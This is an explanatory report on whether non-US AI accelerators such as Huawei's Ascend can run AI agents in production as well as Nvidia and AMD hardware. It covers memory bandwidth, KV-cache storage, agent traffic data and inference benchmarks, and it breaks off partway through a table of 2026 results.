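# Can non-US hardware run AI agents in production as well as US hardware?

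## Hardware stacks and how they serve language models

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used in AI, mainly multiplying very large matrices. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). AI companies use accelerators to train models and then to run them for users, which is called inference. American chips dominate both training and inference. Bertin's *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, estimates that the US company Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips installed worldwide and as much as two thirds of their computing capacity. Bertin rates Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that designs the Ascend accelerators, as the most credible non-US challenger, but considers its chips still technically inferior.

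A growing share of inference comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and rereading a lengthening record of what it has done. European companies that want a second source of computing power have a stake in whether non-US hardware can run these agents in production, for paying users at all hours. So do the US officials who restrict exports of AI chips, because a good substitute would weaken the restrictions.

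### Where a stack comes from

An accelerator needs memory beside it, a network to connect it to other accelerators, servers to hold it, and software to turn a model into instructions it can execute. The accelerator and these other layers make up a hardware stack, and each layer can come from a different country.

People who call a system American or Chinese usually mean the company that designed the chip. Avoiding Nvidia does not necessarily mean avoiding US hardware, because AMD, which sells the main competing GPUs, is also American, as are Google (TPU), Amazon (Trainium), and the smaller firms SambaNova, Cerebras and Groq. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) opens with a list of Nvidia's challengers, all of them US companies. China has its own chip makers. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues,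 2026) searched the documentation of popular models for mentions of seven of them, including Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads. Bertin judges that Europe has no globally significant AI chip designer.

Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Even Nvidia depends on TSMC, a foundry in Taiwan. The fast memory beside the chip, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), also comes from only a few suppliers, of which South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are prominent. A company that designs an accelerator in Paris could therefore still have to wait for capacity at a Taiwanese foundry and buy memory from a Korean firm. The links and switches that connect accelerators come from further suppliers.

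Nvidia's lead has lasted longest in software, the layer that connects the others. Most developers write models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and Nvidia's CUDA platform makes that code run efficiently on Nvidia chips. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN. An adapter called torch_npu lets ordinary PyTorch code run on Huawei's Ascend chips, so developers can change hardware without changing frameworks, though Bertin notes that Chinese developers still report serious usability problems with CANN.

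The last part of the stack is the data centre's operator and the law that binds it. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* rates cloud providers on their exposure to foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act and on where their hardware, firmware and software originate. A provider's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any of eight objectives, so European ownership cannot make up for a foreign dependency elsewhere. The Commission used the scheme to award a contract worth EUR 180 million in April 2026, according to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). At the minimum level it set for the contract, a service would keep running if access to the underlying technology were cut off, but would lose updates and security patches. The top level allows no critical non-EU dependency, and the Commission concedes that this is not achievable for now because Europe relies on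 foreign chips.

US export controls can also apply to chips that no US company sold. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, warned in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including specific Ascend models, risks violating those controls. According to the technology news site The Decoder, BIS reasoned that the chips' designers had used US technology or their makers had used equipment that relies on US software. The rule forbids buying, storing, financing or using an item while knowing that a violation has occurred, and the warning extended to companies outside the United States, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025). "Non-US" is therefore shorthand for the nationality of the accelerator's designer, and the foundry,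 memory, software and applicable law have to be considered separately.

### From prompt to answer

When a user sends a prompt to a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. The accelerator then processes all the input tokens together in a stage called prefill. It uses each of the model's parameters, or weights, in the calculation for every token in the prompt, so it can do many calculations each time it reads a weight from memory. Prefill is therefore usually limited by computing speed.

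In each layer of the model, prefill also produces two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. The system stores them in the KV cache because the model needs them to process later tokens. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for each new token.

Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. The decode stage generates the rest one at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the accelerator must fetch the weights and the KV cache from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes that can reach the chip per second, therefore usually limits decode speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2022 the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold by one measure,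 while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

A machine that is slower than another in prefill can be faster in decode. Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026), in *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, ran a small model, Llama2-7B, on one Nvidia A100 and on a rack of 72 Groq cards. The Groq cards keep the whole model in very fast on-chip memory. Given a prompt of 1,600 tokens, the A100 produced its first output token after 0.1 seconds. The Groq rack took 4.1 seconds because its software fed in the prompt one token at a time. In decode, the rack took 3 milliseconds per token and the A100 took 12 to 14.

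These tendencies shift with the workload. According to *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised inference chips, memory bandwidth matters more for prefill when prompts are very short or very long, and computing speed matters more for decode when the machine serves many requests at once.

### The ceiling on decode speed

For a single request, a simple division gives the highest speed that decode can reach:

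tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To generate each token, the chip reads the weights that the model uses for that token and the request's KV cache. In the experiment by Usami and colleagues, the weights took up 12.56 GiB (13.5 billion bytes) and the A100 could read 1.6 trillion bytes per second. Leaving the cache aside, this limited the speed to about 119 tokens per second, and faster arithmetic would not have raised the limit. They measured 73 to 84 tokens per second, or between 60% and 70% of that limit.

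Spreading a model over several accelerators can raise its maximum generation speed because they read their shares of the weights simultaneously, but the gains diminish quickly. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models Llama 3 70B, with weights of one byte each, on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Dividing the combined bandwidth of 24 GPUs by the size of the weights gives about 1,130 tokens per second. The paper's fuller model gives a maximum of 189, even using a technique that produces several tokens per reading of the weights. The gap is largely due to the network, because the chips must exchange results about four times in each of the model's 80 layers. If each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds, the exchanges alone take 2.2 milliseconds per token, compared with 0.9 milliseconds for reading the weights. A supplier with weaker chips can match a rival's total bandwidth by using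 more of them, but its system will still have this communication delay.

Speculative decoding, the technique Erdil assumed, is another way around the ceiling. A small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Erdil estimates it doubles throughput for the largest Llama model at the same cost per token.

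### Batching

Serving one user at a time wastes most of an accelerator. Having fetched a weight from memory, the chip can apply it to 32 users' tokens almost as quickly as to one, so operators group requests into batches. The gain has a price, because each request brings its own KV cache, and the chip must read all of them before anyone receives the next token. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, an online textbook chapter, gives the minimum time for one decode step as

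(batch size × KV cache per request + size of weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

Usami and colleagues' measurements on the A100 show both effects. The figures are output tokens per second.

| Load on one A100 | 100 tokens in, 100 out | 1,600 tokens in, 1,600 out |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 84 | 73 |
| 32 requests, all users together | 2,144 | 553 |
| 32 requests, each user | 67 | 17 |

With short texts, the card produced 25 times as many tokens, while each user's speed fell by a fifth. With long texts, it produced less than eight times as many, and each user's speed fell by three quarters. Memory capacity was probably also a factor with long texts, because at half a mebibyte per token, the caches of 32 such requests would grow to 50 GiB, more than the card can hold.

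Adding simultaneous requests stops raising throughput once the arithmetic takes as long as reading from memory. On Google's TPU v5e this happens at about 240 requests, which How To Scale Your Model describes as hard to reach outside bulk processing. For long texts, shrinking the cache helps more. The chapter gives the example of a 13-billion-parameter model on eight TPUs with 16 simultaneous requests. Reducing the cache to one fifth of its size raises theoretical throughput from 788 to 2,212 tokens per second and shortens each step from 20 milliseconds to 7, so users also get faster responses.

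Model designers have shrunk the cache much further. Patel and Singh's figures put Llama 3 70B's cache at about 328,000 bytes per token, or 43 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek on its model of the same name, reports 890 bytes per token for the main part of the cache, so that part takes up less than 1 GB for a million tokens.

### Fewer weights, fewer bits, separate machines

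DeepSeek's model also reduces the weights read per token, the other term in the division. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 384 specialised blocks, called experts, and a routing step selects six of them for each token. Every token also uses one shared expert. The model has 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup memory, and uses 16 billion of them per token in decode and 8 billion in prefill. If each parameter took one byte, a single request would read 16 GB per token in decode instead of 552 GB, and the decode ceiling would rise about 35-fold.

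All the experts must still stay in memory, since the next token may be routed to any of them. Batching also helps less at small batch sizes, because different users' tokens are routed to different experts. Erdil's formula, which treats the selection as random, implies that one token uses under 2% of the expert weights in a model like DeepSeek's, a batch of 32 uses about 40%, and a batch of 256 uses nearly all. Additional users share weights that the chip is already reading only once the batch is larger than that. Mixture-of-experts models therefore run best on systems with a lot of memory, many users and a fast network to carry tokens between the accelerators that hold the experts.

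Low-precision number formats shrink every term. A weight takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, one byte in an 8-bit format (FP8), and half a byte in a 4-bit format (FP4). Each halving of precision therefore roughly doubles the decode ceiling for the weights affected, at some risk to accuracy. Whether it also speeds up the arithmetic depends on the chip. DeepSeek stores the expert weights of an earlier model in FP4, which saves memory, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that existing hardware multiplies these weights with 8-bit numbers no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

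Prefill and decode strain different parts of a machine, so operators often run them on different servers. A long prompt then doesn't delay users who are already receiving answers, and the operator can size each group of servers separately. But the KV cache has to cross the network between the two groups. For a 200,000-token prompt, that means moving about 66 GB with a cache like Llama 3 70B's, and under 0.2 GB for the main cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Operators can also use different chips for the two jobs, as SPAD proposes, so a supplier short of fast memory could still make a useful prefill chip.

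### Four tests of a competitive stack

A fair comparison requires the same model to give equally good answers on each hardware stack, but changing the hardware can affect answer quality. Different accelerators add numbers in different orders, which leads to small rounding differences that accumulate. Ríos and colleagues cite work that found accuracy varying by up to 9%, partly because of the inference hardware. A non-US stack that maintains answer quality is competitive if it passes four tests.

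Latency must be acceptable for the task, both in the time to first token and in the output speed each user receives. MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark suite, has allowed Llama 2 70B two seconds for the first token and 200 milliseconds for each one after it. That is five tokens per second, which is tolerable for someone reading along, but an agent that had to write 2,000 tokens before its next action would need almost seven minutes.

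Throughput per chip, the second test, means little without the corresponding latency. The A100 in the table above produces 84 or 2,144 tokens per second, depending on the batch size.

The third test is cost per token, which is the price of running one accelerator for an hour divided by the number of tokens it produces in that hour. At $2 an hour, the rent Erdil assumes for an H100, a card producing 1,000 tokens per second makes a million tokens for 56 cents. A card half as fast has the same cost per token if it costs $1 an hour, so a slower chip can fail the second test and still pass this one.

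Finally, buyers must be able to get the hardware in quantity, so a few excellent demonstration machines are not enough. HBM is scarce for everyone, and Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage, which began in 2025, will last at least until the end of 2027. This test also covers legal risk, because having chips in stock doesn't help a company that considers them too legally risky to use.

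## What agents demand of inference hardware

A chatbot usually answers a message with one call to its model, while a coding agent may need forty calls to fix a bug. The model typically starts by writing a short instruction, such as one to open a file. A program outside the model carries out the instruction, adds the file's contents to the record of the task, and sends the whole record back to the model for the next step. A turn is one model call and the tool work that follows it, and a session is a series of turns that share one growing record. Some agents also start sub-agents, which work on parts of the task in parallel and keep their own records.

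### Agent traffic in practice

The largest published set of agent traffic comes from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers 761 million model calls from 3.2 million users in the United States during one week of June 2026. Users triggered only 13% of these calls directly, and the agent made the rest. The median session had 15 model calls, but a minority of very long sessions raised the mean to 41. There were about as many tool calls as model calls.

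*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected a smaller but more detailed set, the logs of 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026.

| Agent | Source | Model calls | Median input tokens per call | Median output tokens | Input read from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Liu and colleagues | 761 million | 68,000 | 247 | 90% |
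| Claude Code | Zhu and colleagues | 140,000 | about 127,000 | 252 | 95.8% |
| Codex | Zhu and colleagues | 217,000 | about 116,000 | 184 | 95.7% |

Copilot's output figure excludes the hidden reasoning that many models write before they act, while the other two figures include it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier production studies in which ordinary text requests had medians of 750 input tokens and 105 output tokens. An agent's typical input is therefore around a hundred times as long as a chatbot's, but its output is only about twice as long.

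Heavy users have longer inputs. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes 393 Claude Code sessions from the firm's own staff, which its AgentX benchmark replays on different hardware. Their median input is 142,000 tokens, but the firm chose only sessions with at least 20 requests. DeepSeek's average production input of 98,000 tokens lies between the Copilot and AgentX medians.

Agents that do not write code vary more in how much of their input the cache can supply. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft's workplace products. In the Deep Research agent, the median input grew from about 10,000 tokens on the first call to 68,000 on the thirtieth, and the cache supplied 80% of all input. In the enterprise chat product, the cache supplied 27%. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues,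 2026) tested an open-source research agent that averaged 39.5 model calls per task. It could have reused at most 20% of its input, because it spread the calls over many sub-agents with short, separate contexts. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured cache hit rates from 99% for Claude Code down to 1% for a research agent that kept rearranging its context. A cache can reuse text only up to the first token that differs from the previous request, so when an agent rewrites the start of its prompt, everything after the change must be processed again.

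Even a well-behaved coding agent has to do this occasionally. When the context nears the model's limit, the agent has the model summarise it and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. In the Copilot data, only 7.8% of sessions went through compaction, but they accounted for 44% of all tokens. The median compaction removed 73% of the prompt and took 22% of the time spent on the user's request. Little of the next call's prompt was then in the cache.

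### A forty-turn task

Suppose that an agent works for forty turns and that each turn adds 2,500 tokens to the context, including the model's previous output. The first call sends 2,500 tokens, the second 5,000 and the last 100,000. The total is

2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,500 × 820 = 2,050,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of these are new. If the cache keeps everything, it can supply the other 1,950,000, a hit rate of 95%. This rate follows from the structure of the loop and is close to what Zhu and colleagues measured. Longer sessions can reach higher hit rates because each new piece of text is a smaller share of what the agent sends.

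The time the agent spends waiting for the model is

turns × (time to first token + output tokens per turn ÷ output speed)

If each turn produces 500 output tokens, the forty turns take this long:

| Output speed per user | 0.3 seconds to first token | 5 seconds to first token |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens per second | 1,345 seconds | 1,533 seconds |
| 50 tokens per second | 412 seconds | 600 seconds |
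| 150 tokens per second | 145 seconds | 333 seconds |

When the first token arrives quickly, decode accounts for nearly all the waiting time, so tripling the output speed cuts the total wait by almost two thirds. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak et al., 2026) also found, in tests on five agent benchmarks, that decode takes most of the time when caching is effective. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so it matters more to agents than their huge inputs would suggest.

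A slow first token makes waiting a larger share of an agent's running time, because the delay recurs on every turn. *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), a post by doubleAI, a company that optimises inference software, reports that this wait takes up as much as half of each turn on a busy server. Zhu and colleagues estimated 3.1 seconds to first token for Codex and a median decode speed of 61 tokens per second. At those rates the forty turns would take 450 seconds, including 124 seconds of waiting for first tokens.

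### How much memory a session needs

For a model that stores full keys and values in every layer, the size of the KV cache is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. The number of KV heads is how many key-value pairs each layer stores for a token, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Microsoft keeps the details of its production models confidential, so Arya and colleagues used the published design of Llama 2 70B as a stand-in. With 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and two bytes per number, it needs 327,680 bytes per token, the same as Llama 3 70B.

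A session of 100,000 tokens then needs 32.8 GB. A hundred sessions need 3.3 TB, which would fill the memory of 41 Nvidia H100s with 80 GB each and leave no room for the model's weights. On the same assumption, Arya and colleagues estimated that Microsoft would have needed 502 TB to keep the caches of all live Deep Research sessions at their peak of about 11,000.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a much smaller main cache, so the same session takes 89 MB and a hundred such sessions take 8.9 GB. But Chang and colleagues found that one Claude Code session running DeepSeek-V4 could take up 11 GB. Memory capacity can therefore rule out an accelerator for some models but hardly matter for others.

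Long contexts also use up bandwidth, since decode normally reads the session's cache for every output token. At 50 tokens per second, reading one user's 32.8 GB cache takes 1.6 TB per second, the entire bandwidth of the A100 in the earlier examples. At 150 tokens per second, it takes 4.9 TB per second. Operators therefore have to split such a session across several accelerators or use a model with a smaller cache. Zhu and colleagues' logs are consistent with this slowdown. Codex's median decode speed fell from about 74 tokens per second at 12,000 tokens of context to 55 at 185,000, although busy servers and model changes may also have contributed.

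### Storing the cache between turns

The accelerator's HBM is the fastest place for the cache, but it is small and expensive. Operators therefore move idle caches to the server's ordinary memory (DRAM), then to solid-state drives (SSDs), and sometimes to storage shared by many servers. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, uses SSDs this way. Huawei's cloud division has announced a petabyte-scale shared memory pool for agents' caches, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Cloud Unveils Agentic AI Infrastructure Stack*.

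The system normally has to copy a stored cache back into HBM before the next turn can start. Copying the 32.8 GB session's cache within 0.3 seconds requires 109 GB per second, so inference speed also depends on the links between accelerators, server memory and storage. The 89 MB session needs only 0.3 GB per second, which an ordinary SSD can supply.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared two generations of Nvidia hardware under agent traffic. On B300 GPUs, HBM could hold the caches of 43 million tokens. With 384 agents running, it supplied 91% of the input, and server memory supplied just over 1%. On B200 GPUs, HBM could hold the caches of only 22 million tokens. With 196 agents running, it supplied 73% of the input, and server memory supplied almost 20%. The B300 has only 50% more HBM, but the model's weights take up the same space on both GPUs, so the additional memory is free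 for caches. A chip with less HBM than its rival can therefore be at a larger disadvantage than the difference in capacity suggests.

Server memory makes up for part of such a shortage. Quilici and colleagues note that server memory usually holds a copy of everything in HBM, so it is most useful when it offers 1.5 to 3 times as much cache space as HBM. They also found that at high loads the older H200, which has less HBM, relied on server memory so heavily that its latency became unreasonable.

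Most stored caches are waiting for something. The median Copilot tool call finished in 0.17 seconds, but users often take minutes to read a result and write their next message. Chen and colleagues estimated that with 100 live sessions, paused ones hold between 27% and 96% of the memory used for session caches, depending on the workload. Operators have to decide how long to keep them. Zhu and colleagues calculated the effect of different limits from their logs, assuming that a longer pause loses the whole cache:

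| Cache kept for | Possible hit rate | Paused caches, relative to active ones | Prefill work, relative to a cache that never expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.7 times | 18.9 times |
| 5 minutes | about 94% | 1.9 times | 7.4 times |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.1 times | 1.8 times |

Commercial services already make this trade-off. *TokTier* (2026) reports that, in the same logs, the cache supplied 96% of the input after pauses of less than a minute, 70% after five to fifteen minutes and 17% after more than an hour. Keeping caches for very long gains little. In Arya and colleagues' simulation, dropping caches after an idle hour cut Microsoft's cached data from 502 TB to 141 TB and raised the share of calls that had to recompute their context only from 4.1% to 4.5%.

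Compression helps when memory is even tighter. With a tenth of the memory needed to keep every cache in the busiest hour, discarding the least recently used caches forced 63% of calls to recompute. Keeping a 4-bit copy instead reduced this to 13.6%, though lower precision can affect the answers.

### Sending requests to the right machine

A cache helps only if the next request reaches a machine that can read it. A conventional load balancer sends each request to the least busy server, which suits independent chat requests but can separate an agent from its cache. When consecutive calls in Microsoft's Deep Research stayed on the same group of servers, the cache supplied 89% of the input. When the next call to the same model went to another group in the same region, the share fell to 29%. Only 2% of calls moved this way, and the sessions that moved may have differed in other ways. However,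 a simpler Microsoft assistant that used a single model showed a similar drop.

The same problem occurs inside one machine. Quilici and colleagues tested a configuration of Nvidia's GB200 in which each GPU kept a private part of the cache. Sessions often landed on the wrong GPU, and the cache hit rate was 28.8% when 96% was possible.

Operators can use a cache-aware router, which tracks which machine holds each session's cache and weighs that against how busy the machine is. They can also move caches between machines, which takes network bandwidth, or keep them in storage that all machines can read. More memory alone does not solve the problem. Arya and colleagues calculated that even with unlimited memory, 20% of Deep Research calls would have to recompute their context if each group of servers could use only its own caches, versus 5% if all caches were shared. The router can also become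 a bottleneck, because its work grows with the number and length of the sessions it tracks.

### What a cache miss costs

If the cache is lost before the last turn of the forty-turn task, the accelerator has to process 100,000 tokens instead of 2,500. On a system that prefills 10,000 tokens per second for this user, the wait grows from a quarter of a second to ten seconds. Other users may also wait longer, because a long prefill competes with their requests.

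Small differences between high hit rates matter because a fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of tokens the system has to prefill. Even at the 95.7% hit rate that Zhu and colleagues measured, only 19% of the prefilled tokens were new. The rest were text that the services had already processed but no longer had in the cache, or outputs that they had not stored. The load also comes in bursts. Fewer than one call in ten required 10,000 or more tokens of prefill, but these calls accounted for over 70% of all prefilled tokens.

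Prices reflect the difference between processing tokens and reading them from a cache. In the Claude Opus price list that Zhu and colleagues used, a million tokens cost $6.25 to process and cache, $0.50 to read from the cache, and $25 to generate as output. At these prices, the forty-turn task, with 20,000 output tokens, would cost $2.10. Without caching, it would cost $10.75 at the ordinary input price of $5 per million tokens.

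A cache miss can also put the agent back in a queue. *Continuum* (2025), a proposal for scheduling agents, points out that if the system evicts a session's cache, the session may have to wait for free memory again on each turn. Estimates that count only recomputation leave out this delay.

Fast prefill therefore still matters, even though the cache supplies most of the input. It determines how quickly a system recovers from cache misses and compaction, and how well it handles sub-agents, which start without a session cache. In SemiAnalysis' dataset, 44% of sessions used sub-agents. Several can start at once, and each adds a new prefill and a new cache. Copilot's agents ran less in parallel, with a median of only 1.15 simultaneous model calls in requests where calls overlapped.

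### Tools and the CPU

CPUs, not accelerators, run an agent's tool commands, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the system. In five of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues tested, tools and other components outside the language model took at least as much time as the model. For an agent that operated a desktop computer, the sandbox took over 70% of the time. A sandbox's peak memory use was typically about 0.8 GB but reached 28 GB when an agent compiled and tested software.

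Coding agents depend more on the model, though this varies by request. For the median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs, the model took 29 seconds and the tools took 0.3 seconds. Across all requests, however, tools took 60% of the total time because a few builds and test runs lasted minutes or hours. A faster accelerator therefore speeds up the typical request a great deal but the longest ones very little.

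CPUs also prepare the model's input. A server that doesn't save earlier results has to split the whole text into tokens again on each turn. *TokTier* calculates that in the median Claude Code step, the full text was 155 times as long as the new part. The CPU and its software can therefore slow down an agent even when the accelerator is fast enough.

### Slow responses in long chains

Each turn depends on the one before, so an agent has to wait for every slow response. If one response in a hundred is very slow, a chat user rarely sees one, but a forty-turn task has a 33% chance of at least one. The chance rises to 63% for a session of 100 calls, a length that about one Copilot session in ten exceeds. These figures assume that delays are independent. In practice, delays cluster when servers are busy, so they affect fewer tasks but may slow the same task repeatedly.

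Parallel sub-agents add to the problem, because the main agent often has to wait for the slowest. If each of ten sub-agents has a one-in-ten chance of a slow response, there is a 65% chance that at least one will be slow. Tool failures also lengthen the chain of model calls. In 9% of Copilot requests, the agent hit repeated tool failures, and the median such request needed 36 model calls.

Operators therefore look at the 90th or 99th percentile of latency as well as the average. To keep these figures low, a system needs spare capacity, balanced routing and predictable software. A chip's peak speed is a poor predictor of them.

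### Which jobs can run more slowly

Agents that people supervise need the fastest responses. According to Quilici and colleagues, the 90th percentile wait for the first token in production agent services is usually between 0.2 and 5 seconds, and anything beyond 5 to 10 seconds is hardly suitable for online use. Output speed has no similar limit, but developers can compare it with Claude Code's median in Zhu and colleagues' logs, which was 47 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token. At 15 tokens per second, the forty-turn task would keep a developer waiting for over 22 minutes instead of about seven.

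That delay is harmless if the agent works overnight and the developer reads the result in the morning. Batch jobs, such as classifying a company's contracts or analysing a year of support tickets, can wait even longer. For all these jobs, the operator can run large batches, accept slow output for each task, and choose hardware by its cost per token. The operator can also run them on hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Copilot's daytime traffic reached four to five times its baseline and fell sharply overnight, so an operator that buys enough accelerators for the day has many to spare at night.

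Slower output still requires more memory, because each session stays open longer. If a new forty-turn task starts every second and tools take no time, a system that generates 150 tokens per second for each user has about 145 tasks in progress, while one that generates 50 has 412. The slower system completes the same number of tasks per hour but must store almost three times as many caches.

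## How inference systems are benchmarked and what US systems achieve

As more agents share a chip, its total output rises but each agent slows down. Benchmarks therefore run the same test at several loads and plot a curve of output speed per user against throughput per chip.

### The throughput–speed curve

The earlier figures for one request and for 32 requests on an A100 are two points on such a curve. Providers sell different points at different prices. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) explains that a "fast mode" needs no special hardware. The provider runs smaller batches, so the same hourly GPU cost is spread over fewer tokens and each token costs more. Analysts call the line through a system's best settings its Pareto frontier. No other tested setting beats a point on this line in both speed and throughput.

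The curves of two systems can cross, so each vendor can quote a point where its own product wins. In August 2026, Quilici and colleagues tested AMD's MI355X and several Nvidia systems on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion parameters. With ATOM, AMD's inference engine (the software that schedules requests and runs the model), the MI355X delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 over part of the range. When both vendors' systems ran the open-source engine SGLang, Nvidia's cost per token was up to five times lower at 150 tokens per second per user.

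One system's lead over another also changes along the curve. A system can serve only a few users near its top speed, so a newer system can look far better at a speed the older one barely reaches, though the two may be fairly close at lower speeds.

Neither axis includes the wait for the first token. In one AgentX test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, a scheduling change in SGLang raised output throughput by 141% and made the stream of tokens much steadier. The median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A chart of throughput against output speed would show only the improvement, although both waits are too long for anyone working with an agent. Quilici and colleagues therefore also use an experimental combined measure:

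output tokens ÷ (time to first token + output tokens ÷ output speed)

For an answer of 444 tokens generated at 100 tokens per second, this measure gives 94 tokens per second if the first token arrives after 0.3 seconds and 47 if it arrives after 5. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* advises buyers to check any win on this measure against the separate figures for speed and first-token delay.

Throughput figures also depend on which tokens they include. AgentX's median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. For such a request, counting both input and output gives a throughput about 320 times as high as counting output alone, even if nearly all the input came from the cache.

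### InferenceX and AgentX

InferenceX is an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reruns as software changes. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) renamed it from InferenceMAX. The benchmark's older tests send independent requests of fixed length, usually 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The AgentX scenario, added in August 2026, replays the 393 Claude Code sessions described earlier.

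SemiAnalysis cut each prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced every block with a code. The replay tool fills these blocks with synthetic programming text, so the replay contains none of the original text. Prompts that began identically still do, so the cache can reuse about as much as it could in the original session. The replay tool sends a request only after the requests it depends on have finished and the recorded pause for tool use (a median of 3.84 seconds) has passed, so a faster system gets through more of each session in the same time. The load is the number of agents, and the number of simultaneous requests exceeds that number whenever agents start sub-agents.

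Each run starts partway through the sessions, with caches already filled, and measurement then lasts one hour. The main results are output throughput per chip, the wait for the first token, and an output speed based on the 90th percentile of the gap between tokens. SemiAnalysis also reports throughput per megawatt and per dollar, using its own estimates of what each system costs to own.

Some of AgentX's design choices affect which systems score well. Synthetic text would distort the measured benefit of speculative decoding, so AgentX fixes the share of drafted tokens that the model accepts at a level measured on real coding tasks. It caps pauses at five minutes, which leaves out the longer breaks after which real services often lose their caches. The first version also allows caches in server memory but not on SSDs, which may penalise systems designed around cheap storage. SemiAnalysis'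 *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* points out that AgentX measures how a system serves an agent and cannot show whether the agent did its job correctly.

At launch, AgentX covered Nvidia's RTX Pro servers, H200, B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, and AMD's MI300X, MI325X and MI355X. As of about September 2026, the chip pages of SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* listed nine products, all from Nvidia or AMD, so no non-US chip had a public curve there. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, analyses a trace of Huawei's Ascend 950DT running DeepSeek V4, which shows how computation and communication overlap. The closest substitute for an independent curve is DeepSeek's own comparison of its two production platforms.

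### Other benchmarks

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a second hardware test with recorded coding sessions, *AA-AgentPerf*, which measures how many agents a system can serve while meeting fixed limits on speed and delay. According to Forkast, the loosest tier requires 20 tokens per second per user and a first token within 10 seconds for 95% of requests. The strictest requires 180 tokens per second and a first token within 3 seconds. A buyer who knows which tier a product needs can read the capacity directly, without interpreting a curve.

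Any vendor can submit a configuration, so Huawei or another non-US chip designer could enter the comparison. The launch results for DeepSeek V4 Pro covered the B300, GB300, H200 and MI355X. Nvidia tuned and submitted the B300 and GB300 configurations, while Artificial Analysis built the other two, so part of Nvidia's lead over AMD may reflect more expert tuning.

MLPerf Inference, the older industry suite, offers less evidence on agents. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* reported that the GB300 set nearly every inference record in a 2025 round. Chinese designers have also taken part, including Biren, which entered its BR104 in 2022 on image recognition and BERT, a language model thousands of times smaller than those that agents use now. Such results are weak evidence of how hardware handles long sessions with large caches.

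### What US systems achieve on agent traffic

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs belong to three generations: Hopper (H100 and H200), Blackwell (B200 and B300) and Rubin. The B200 and B300 come in servers of eight. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each use fast links to connect 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 does the same with Rubin GPUs.

The table shows some of the main results from 2026. DeepSeek distributes both of its models listed there with 4-bit expert weights, and Blackwell and Rubin chips can calculate directly in 4-bit formats.

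| System | Model | Workload | Speed per user, tokens per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AgentX | 160 | Up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt |
| GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | AA-AgentPerf | At least 20 | 91,507 agents per megawatt |
| B200 with doubleAI's engine | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | AgentX, 1,024 agents | About 40 | Nearly 5,000 output tokens per second per GPU |
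| Google TPUv7 | Qwen3.5 397B in FP8 | Fixed, 8,000 in and 1,000 out | 20 | 9,364 input and output tokens per second per chip |

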